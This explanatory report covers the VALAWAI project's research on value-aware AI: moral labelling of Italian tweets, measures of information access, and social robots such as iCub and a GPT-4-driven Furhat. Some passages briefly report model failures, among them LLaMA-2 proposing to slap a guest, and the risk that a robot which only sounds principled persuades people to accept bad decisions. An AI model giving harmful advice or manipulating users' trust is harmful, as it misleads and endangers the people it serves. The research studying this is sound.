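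The program compares arguments one at a time and never adds them up. A hundred people with weights of 2 would still lose to Ana. This protects individuals, but it leaves the program without a verdict when the stakes are equal. If an action would save five lives and end one, for example, and all six people have the same weight, each argument on one side cancels those on the other. Many people would say that the numbers should at least break the tie, and contractualists have long disagreed about how to allow for this.

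The weights are a bigger practical problem. Comparing Ana's 3 with Ben's 2 assumes that both use the scale the same way, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that people could exaggerate their weights to win. The researchers expect that in practice designers will set the weights or a system will infer them from context, which again gives the designer power over what values mean. They also describe the link between an argument's strength and Scanlon's idea of reasonable rejection as informal. The program produces a single verdict without discussion, whereas people usually settle such matters by talking.

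### From a post to a moral label

Sony's coordinator, Giulio Prevedello, is a mathematician who studies social media. According to AI-PHI's *Session 18*, the announcement of a 2025 talk, his doctorate was on models of how immune cells multiply, and he later worked on DNA damage before joining Sony CSL to study news, polarisation and what makes music successful. Pietro Gravino and Vittorio Loreto, a physicist at Sapienza University of Rome, had worked on recommender systems that help people discover new things. With Prevedello, they had studied the supply of and demand for news during the COVID-19 pandemic. Emanuele Brugnoli, of Sony's laboratory in Rome, had studied echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions like their own. Remi van Trijp is a linguist who works on computer models of grammar.

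The team classifies moral language with moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and purity/degradation. Its supporters believe that these concerns evolved and are innate and universal, though different groups emphasise them to different degrees. Other psychologists dispute this. The number of pairs also varies, and one of the Sony team's diagrams includes a sixth, liberty/oppression.

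The system that Prevedello and colleagues presented in 2025 would label a post "care/harm" if, for example, it urged the government to let a rescue ship dock. It would also extract the post's keywords and measure how toxic its language is, then group it with similar posts into a cluster that represents a viewpoint, and summarise the cluster. Journalists could use a web interface to compare the viewpoints on immigration. Ordinary users would get a browser plug-in that shows how well a post matches their own moral profile and recommends something from another viewpoint.

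### Five years of Italian tweets

The team's main evidence that moral labels are useful comes from *Fine-Grained Clustering of Social Media* (2024), by Brugnoli, Gravino and colleagues. They collected tweets about immigration that Italian news outlets and political accounts posted between 2018 and 2022.

| | Accounts | Tweets | Retweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable news outlets | 403 | 130,398 | 362,595 |
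| Questionable news outlets | 76 | 23,033 | 345,624 |
| Political entities | 37 | 22,507 | 976,033 |
| Total | 516 | 175,938 | 1,684,252 |

Political accounts received about 43 retweets per tweet, questionable outlets 15 and reliable outlets fewer than 3. The researchers linked two accounts if the same people retweeted both, correcting for popularity, and then used an algorithm to divide the network into communities. They did this once with all the tweets and once with only those that a language model had labelled as moral.

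The network of all the tweets split into two large political blocs and a few unaligned news sources. The network of moral tweets separated the far left from the rest of the left, and the populist Five Star Movement from the right, which is closer to the real party landscape. Care/harm was less important to the communities on the right, while loyalty/betrayal and authority/subversion were less important to those on the left and in the centre.

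Brugnoli and colleagues conclude that moral content reveals political groups in finer detail. They shuffled the accounts 10,000 times to test whether the finer communities fit inside the broad ones better than chance would predict. This test does not rule out that any smaller set of tweets would split the network more finely. Repeating the analysis on random samples with as many tweets as the moral set would show whether that is the case. The moral profiles also call for some caution. A follower's community and moral profile both come from the same retweets, so some similarity within each community is likely from the start.

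### Two ways to find moral language

The labels in the Italian study came from BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018, which the team trained further on hand-labelled tweets. Prevedello and colleagues describe this classifier as very accurate but limited to the topics in its training data. For example, a model trained on posts about immigration may not detect an appeal to fairness in a debate about pensions. Current large language models can label posts on unfamiliar topics without such training, though somebody would still need to check their labels against human judgement.

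The alternative is frame extraction, which uses software to look for frames, the typical situations that words bring to mind. "Betray", for example, suggests a traitor, a victim and a broken trust, whether the topic is migration or football. The software can therefore work across topics and show which words led to each label. In *Adversarial Behaviour in Moral Value Expression*, Prevedello, Verheyen and colleagues (2025) combined frame extraction with a statistical analysis of English tweets to study how online hostility relates to moral language.

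The team found that frame extraction has low sensitivity and high specificity, meaning that it misses many moral posts but rarely labels one wrongly. For example, if 200 out of 1,000 posts appealed to loyalty, software with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 98% would find 60 of them and wrongly flag 16 of the other 800. A journalist could use the result to find clear examples, but not to measure how common loyalty is in the debate, because the count would be 76 instead of 200. The grammar-based version also covered only a few values.

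The choice of detector can change the findings. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) used a neural classifier instead of a word list to reanalyse a collection of online posts about personal conflicts. With the word list, posts about family appeared to be mostly about care, loyalty and sanctity, but with the classifier only loyalty stood out. In judgements about roommates, the leading concern changed from care to fairness. A claim that the left and right have different moral profiles would therefore be safer if two detectors produced the same result.

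### The missing plug-in

The web interface for exploring public debate reached the prototype stage, and CORDIS lists a "moral observatory platform" among the project's deliverables. In February 2025, Prevedello still presented the plug-in as future work. VALAWAI's *Social media*, the project's documentation for this application, still said in December 2025 that both systems "will be developed". CORDIS lists no plug-in, and the project has published no test of one with users.

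The project has not tested whether moral labels can reduce polarisation. The plug-in might make people more curious about their opponents, but it could also annoy them. Hospital del Mar's work gives some reason for doubt, because the most devoted partisans did not respond to messages about accuracy and may respond no better to recommendations from the other side.

### Counting bits of information

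Sony and Hospital del Mar worked together on measuring access to information, one of the project's three conditions for awareness. In *Notes on Measures for Information Access in Neuroscience and AI Systems*, Prevedello, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues (2024) borrow the distinction between structural and functional connectivity from brain research. Structural connectivity is the wiring that lets one part of a system send information to another. Functional connectivity is the part of that wiring that affects what the receiver does. Even the wiring is hard to map in a brain, unlike in an AI system.

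Two independent coin tosses, X and Z, each recorded as 0 or 1, can illustrate their measure, conditional mutual information. Suppose first that the output Y is X XOR Z, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. For someone who knows only Z, Y still has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Learning X removes all of it, so X carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about Y given Z.

If Y copies Z, anyone who knows Z already knows Y, so X has no uncertainty left to remove and the result is 0. In the XOR case, X reveals nothing about Y unless Z is also known, so a simple correlation between X and Y would miss the connection.

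The researchers tried the measure on a simulated recommender with 171,067 tweets. It scored each tweet for a user as

λ × (moral similarity) + (1 − λ) × (topic similarity),

where λ sets how much the moral part counts. With λ at 0, the moral detector contributed no information. Its contribution was highest at 1, when the recommender ignored the topic altogether. Values of 0.5 and 0.7 lost little of the moral information, so the researchers consider them reasonable compromises. Adding noise to the moral labels reduced the contribution, as it should.

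A system can score highly on this measure without understanding values. In the XOR example, X is a meaningless coin toss, yet it scores a full bit. Swapping the labels "care" and "loyalty" throughout the detector's output would not change the measure, because it depends on how the signals vary together, not on what they stand for. A high score isn't necessarily good for users either. This recommender favours tweets that match a user's existing moral profile, so the settings that use moral information most could also create the strongest echo chamber. Prevedello and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine other aspects of awareness.

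### Preferences or fixed categories

On one of their slides, Prevedello and colleagues define a moral value as a preference over states of the world and then list the five pairs of moral foundations theory. The definition does not fit easily with the list, because people can post about the same pair and want very different things to happen. One person may demand that ships rescue drowning migrants, and another may claim that migrants endanger local children. Both posts are about care and harm, and the classifier gives them the same label because it does not separate the two halves of a pair.

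Defining values as preferences captures that difference. It lets a program compare outcomes and lets two communities mean different things by "fairness", as IIIA-CSIC found with its uHelp app. Montes, Osman and colleagues had criticised researchers for treating values as labels, which is roughly what the social media software does. The project's official objective also calls for AI that can "acquire and maintain a value system", and software with a fixed list of categories cannot acquire a new category. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues report the same limit in their framework, which cannot discover a value that its designers left out.

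Fixed categories have practical advantages, though. A tweet rarely contains enough information to reconstruct its author's preferences, and nobody could interview the people behind 1.7 million retweets. People can label posts by hand using five categories, and researchers can use the same ones to compare thousands of accounts over several years. This may be enough to map which moral concerns dominate a debate.

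The present labels are not enough for the plug-in. According to the CORDIS report, the findings will make it possible to recommend posts from the other side that are close to a user's moral profile. With these labels, the plug-in could recommend the post about endangered children to someone who cares about drowning migrants, as a good moral match. Their shared concern might start a conversation, or the post might confirm what the user already thought about the other side. To tell these cases apart, the software would need information about what each author wants to happen, which is part of a preference but is missing from the category labels.

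## The Italian Institute of Technology and Ghent University: social robots

Ghent University is building a home robot for VALAWAI. Unlike software that labels tweets, the robot can ask people what they want, and it can also see and hear what they are doing. The Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) studies what people believe about robots. This research matters because a robot that talks well about values could convince people that it understands more than it does.

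Agnieszka Wykowska leads the Italian work, which is part of IIT's research on social cognition between humans and robots. Serena Marchesi has worked with Wykowska on how people explain robots' behaviour, and both helped Hospital del Mar with the contract-based model. Ziggy O'Reilly, who joined the group as a doctoral student, has a master's degree in biological art from the University of Western Australia and took a summer programme in bioethics at Yale, according to IIT's *People Search*.

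Tony Belpaeme and Giulio Antonio Abbo do most of the work in Ghent. Belpaeme had worked with Luc Steels long before the project, and in 2005 they published simulations in which software agents developed shared colour categories by playing language games. Steels brought the VALAWAI partners together, so their earlier work may explain why Ghent is among them, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### Measuring the intentional stance

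Before VALAWAI began, Wykowska's group had developed a questionnaire, the InStance Test, to find out whether people adopt the intentional stance towards a robot. Each item shows a sequence of photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid, doing something in an everyday setting. Participants judge whether a mentalistic or a mechanistic explanation fits better. If iCub looked at a ball, for example, the mentalistic explanation might be that it was curious, and the mechanistic one that its cameras were tracking a moving object.

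Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* describes how the group used the test. Some participants watched videos beside an iCub that made eye contact, laughed at funny scenes and seemed awed by beautiful ones. Others sat beside an iCub that only beeped and could not follow their gaze. Everyone took the test before and after the session. The expressive robot made people more inclined to attribute its behaviour to mental states.

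High-school students attributed more intentionality to robots after a lecture on how robots work, and students on scientific and technical courses did so more than those on artistic ones.

A high score does not show, however, that someone believes the robot has a mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can take Dennett's intentional stance, explaining and predicting behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires, without thinking that those mental states exist. A chess player can say that a program "wants" to trap the queen without believing that it has desires. Datteri adds that researchers have rarely asked people directly, in experiments on human-robot interaction, whether they think robots' minds are real. The InStance Test is therefore better evidence about how people explain robots' behaviour than about whether they mistakenly believe robots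 are aware, which is what worries the project's researchers.

### Blaming a robot

People who see intentions in a robot may also hold it responsible for what it does. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven experiments on this, using short stories adapted from earlier research on human agents. In the stories, a robot or a human does something that has a good or bad side effect. In the best-known story from the earlier research, a company chairman approves a profitable plan without caring how it affects the environment. Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally if the plan damages it, but few say that the chairman helped it intentionally if the plan improves it.

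When the stories described mental states, participants held both the robot and the human more responsible for bad effects than for good ones. They also thought the human's bad effects were more intentional than the good ones, but made no such distinction for the robot. They judged the robot this way when they had first read a description of iCub. When they had seen pictures of a humanoid robot instead, they held it no more responsible for bad effects than for good ones.

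The researchers then removed the references to mental states from the stories. Participants now considered good effects more intentional than bad ones, whether the agent was a robot or a human. They also gave more praise for good effects than blame for bad ones. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people fall back on charitable explanations when they aren't told what the agent was thinking. If so, a manufacturer's choice of words could affect how much people blame a machine, and perhaps how much they blame the manufacturer.

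In a 2024 conference paper that CORDIS lists among the project's publications, the same three researchers reported that moral narratives about robots make people more likely to adopt the intentional stance. The cause is hard to isolate because the stories about side effects also encouraged the intentional stance. O'Reilly thinks that the mentalistic language in those stories may be the reason. Moral stories usually contain a good deal of such language too, so the morality itself may contribute less than the vocabulary. The three researchers have also studied how people justify holding a humanoid robot responsible.

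*Value Projection*, another experiment with iCub, compared three ways of describing the robot's ability to make moral decisions. Participants tended to see iCub as a moral agent regardless of the description, probably because it looks human. Those given no indication that it could make moral decisions were less likely to adopt the intentional stance.

Ciupinska, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) studied which values people want a robot to respect. In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot*, iCub described 30 domestic scenarios to participants, in which an action violated privacy, freedom or social norms to varying degrees. Participants tolerated violations of freedom most and violations of social norms least. In the study's first version, *From labs to living rooms* (2024), participants also took longer to respond when the violation was more severe.

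The researchers wanted an implicit measure of how much each value matters, one that does not rely on self-reports. Response time is a candidate, but a long pause could also mean that a scenario was confusing. iCub also only talked about the actions rather than performing them, and people who calmly accept a sentence about a robot restricting someone's freedom might react differently to a robot that blocked their way.

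### A robot that can see the room

Ghent's first robot for the project could see, hear and talk, but no part of it checked values. In *I Was Blind but Now I See*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2023) used a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected from behind. Its camera supplies one picture every five seconds, and its own software turns speech into text and detects when the speaker has finished. A program called the conversation manager puts the pictures and text into one prompt, in order of arrival, and sends it to GPT-4 whenever the user has spoken. While waiting for the reply, Furhat looks away to signal that it is not listening, and then it reads the reply aloud.

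Pictures soon make a prompt long, slow to process and expensive. When four have accumulated, the manager has a language model describe the first three and replaces them with the description. If someone speaks between the second and third pictures, the manager replaces only the first two, so that events stay in order. At least one picture always remains. Abbo and Belpaeme found that sending a picture only when the user spoke made the replies worse, because the model gave too much weight to the image and too little to the conversation.

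The researchers prompted GPT-4 to play a friendly, curious child, treat the pictures as what it sees and keep its answers short. They chose a child because the persona reduced unwanted messages about what the model can and cannot do. This improves the conversation but also removes some reminders that the user is talking to a language model.

Abbo and Belpaeme report six sessions in everyday settings:

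- In a lab with dark windows, the robot inferred that it was late and advised the user not to work too long.
- In a kitchen, it saw that someone was cooking and suggested dishes.
- In front of a coffee machine, the user asked for help with "this", and the robot explained how to use the machine.
- At the front door, it noticed a bright rain jacket and asked about the weather.
- In a bathroom, a person lying on the floor asked for help. The robot recognised the problem and offered advice, in a voice far too calm for the occasion.
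- In a bedroom, it helped someone choose between a T-shirt and a jacket with a hood on a rainy day.

These sessions show that the parts work together, but not whether the robot benefits anyone, since they included no comparison with another system and no measure of users' wellbeing. Abbo and Belpaeme say that a rigorous evaluation would have to establish whether the conversations are engaging. Replies took about a second in the morning but up to seven seconds later in the day. The robot also missed gestures, remembered nothing from earlier conversations and could lose track of a task. In the bathroom session, which comes closest to a question of values, the robot relied entirely on what GPT-4 had learned about people in trouble.

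### Testing what the models have learned

The Ghent and Italian teams examined that learning directly in June 2023. In *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues gave five language models 20 domestic situations, such as a guest asking whether there is a safe in the house. Each model answered every question three times, and three people each answered every question once. The researchers recruited 300 raters online and kept the 222 who passed a control question. Each rater scored the answers from one source from 1 to 10 on how much sense they made and how much the rater agreed with them. The researchers used the agreement score to measure value alignment.

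The people who rated the models also saw a set of a model's answers beside a set from a human. They chose the set they preferred and guessed which one came from a computer.

| Source of answers | Makes sense | Value alignment | Preferred the model | Identified the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8.55 | 7.93 | 22 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-4 | 9.00 | 8.19 | 30 of 37 | 24 of 37 |
| PaLM-2 | 8.87 | 8.23 | 28 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
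| LLaMA-2 | 6.54 | 5.25 | 7 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| BLOOM | 6.27 | 4.65 | 4 of 34 | 21 of 34 |
| Humans | 8.72 | 7.67 | – | – |

The best models did as well as the three human participants, though a different three people might have scored quite differently. One participant, a 67-year-old man, said he would take a child's side over a snack the mother had forbidden. Abbo and colleagues suggest that he may have wanted to spoil the child, as a grandfather might. Such an answer lowers an average agreement score because it is unusual, even if it expresses a value many families would recognise. At the other extreme, LLaMA-2 proposed slapping a guest who asked about the family's finances.

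Abbo and colleagues conclude that language models can be value-aligned, and they call alignment a requirement for value awareness. This requirement fits the consortium's definition but not Steels's, which allows awareness without alignment. They also write that deciding whether a model is value-aware requires first asking whether it can be conscious. Sierra's later account treats value awareness and consciousness as separate questions.

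For a second test, reported in *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) generated 12 images of home life, two of them meant to contain nothing important, and asked 14 people to identify the relevant element in each. In May 2024 they put much the same question to GPT-4o and four versions of LLaVA, an open model that accepts images. A score of 1 would mean that a model always matched the most common human answer. The largest LLaVA scored 0.42, GPT-4o 0.33 and the weakest model 0.14, but the differences between the models were not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

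The annotators did not agree much with each other either, even though the models' scores look poor. For a picture of a dog being sick on a carpet, only five of the 14 gave the answer that became the standard, so the average annotator would have scored 0.36 on that image. For a picture of a family absorbed in their phones, the most common comment was that the image looked deformed. In 16% of the mismatches, the model showed more awareness of the situation than most annotators had. For example, several models expressed concern for a woman who had slipped in the bathroom, while most annotators only pointed to her. The models also had real failures, such as one that responded to a man crying in the shower with advice about keeping the bathroom clean.

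The instructions to the annotators and the models didn't mention values, so the experiment tested what the models notice more than whether they recognise values. The models in both tests are now long out of date. *RobotValues*, a 2026 benchmark from outside the project, is a more useful test for a household robot. It pairs an image with two plausible actions that favour different values, such as privacy and safety. The models it tested had default preferences among values, with compliance and conformity relatively low. A robot with such defaults could clash with a household that cares strongly about rules, and Ciupinska and colleagues' participants were least tolerant of broken norms.

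### From the laboratory to older people's homes

Abbo and Belpaeme's *Values in Social Robots* (2025) describes their plan to add the missing check on values. The Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for passing messages between independent programs, would connect the modules. Existing packages would handle perception and basic interaction at C0 and C1, the two lower levels of the project's RGNW architecture. Language models at the top level, C2, would interpret the situation, work out which values were at stake and prompt the robot to adapt.

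This plan puts a language model in the part of the system meant to supervise the others. Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge that such models do not reason transparently or verifiably and that their training data favours Western values. As an alternative, they considered a formal model of values, like IIIA-CSIC's alignment score. A formal model would be easier to inspect, but somebody would have to turn the untidy details of home life into states that a program can compare. In a hybrid, the language model might describe the situation and the formal model judge it, though a wrong description would still produce a wrong judgement.

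By 2026 the robot's purpose had narrowed to conversation with older people at home. In Sierra's account, C1 generates possible replies and C2 lets through only those that respect values such as dignity and privacy. For example, if someone repeats a story, C2 should block a reply that would make the person feel ignored. Sierra writes that the robot can also detect when a conversation moves from hobbies to personal memories or health, and treats this as a sign of growing trust. He gives no number of participants and no results from home trials.

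The people in Ghent's first focus group were between 15 and 29 and had no experience with robots. They saw domestic robots mainly as tools for housework and worried about safety and privacy. An 80-year-old who lives alone might care more about company. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed the concerns that researchers had raised about robots in healthcare, education and homes, checked the results with two groups of technology ethicists, and turned them into a web tool called the HRI Value Compass. The concerns include people becoming attached to robots and robots replacing human contact, which suggests that a lonely person's growing trust in a robot is not necessarily good.

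### When the impression outruns the machine

The project warns that users wrongly credit AI with intentions and awareness of values, and that this can be dangerous. Yet CORDIS also lists a project report on how best to help people see AI systems as moral agents. The two aims are compatible if the systems deserve to be seen that way. A robot whose C2 reliably blocks disrespectful replies would deserve it to some extent. Ghent's 2023 Furhat did not, but a user hearing its advice in the bathroom could easily have thought it did.

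The researchers still have a reasonable case for studying the perception. Abbo and Belpaeme, in *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (2023), note that people typically assume there are intentions behind a robot's actions, so designers cannot avoid the problem by leaving values out. People may also be less naive than the warning implies. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a survey of 975 people, participants rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. They were more willing to attribute moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, to AI systems. People can apparently hold a machine to moral standards without thinking that it feels anything.

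*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites evidence that whether people accept a robot's decisions depends on whether they think it can make choices in line with values. A robot that only sounds principled could therefore persuade people to accept bad decisions.

The consortium's remedy is to make behaviour explainable, but how useful an explanation is depends on its source. Abbo and colleagues admit that a language model's account of its own answer is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced that answer. Such an account could make a robot more persuasive without making it easier to understand. If C2 instead recorded that it had blocked a reply because the reply would reveal a health problem to a visitor, an engineer could check the explanation against what the software did.

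Users would benefit only if such explanations helped them judge the robot better. Researchers could check this by asking people to predict what the robot will do in new situations, including ones where it fails. Ratings of trust or moral agency are not enough, because they can rise while people's predictions get worse.
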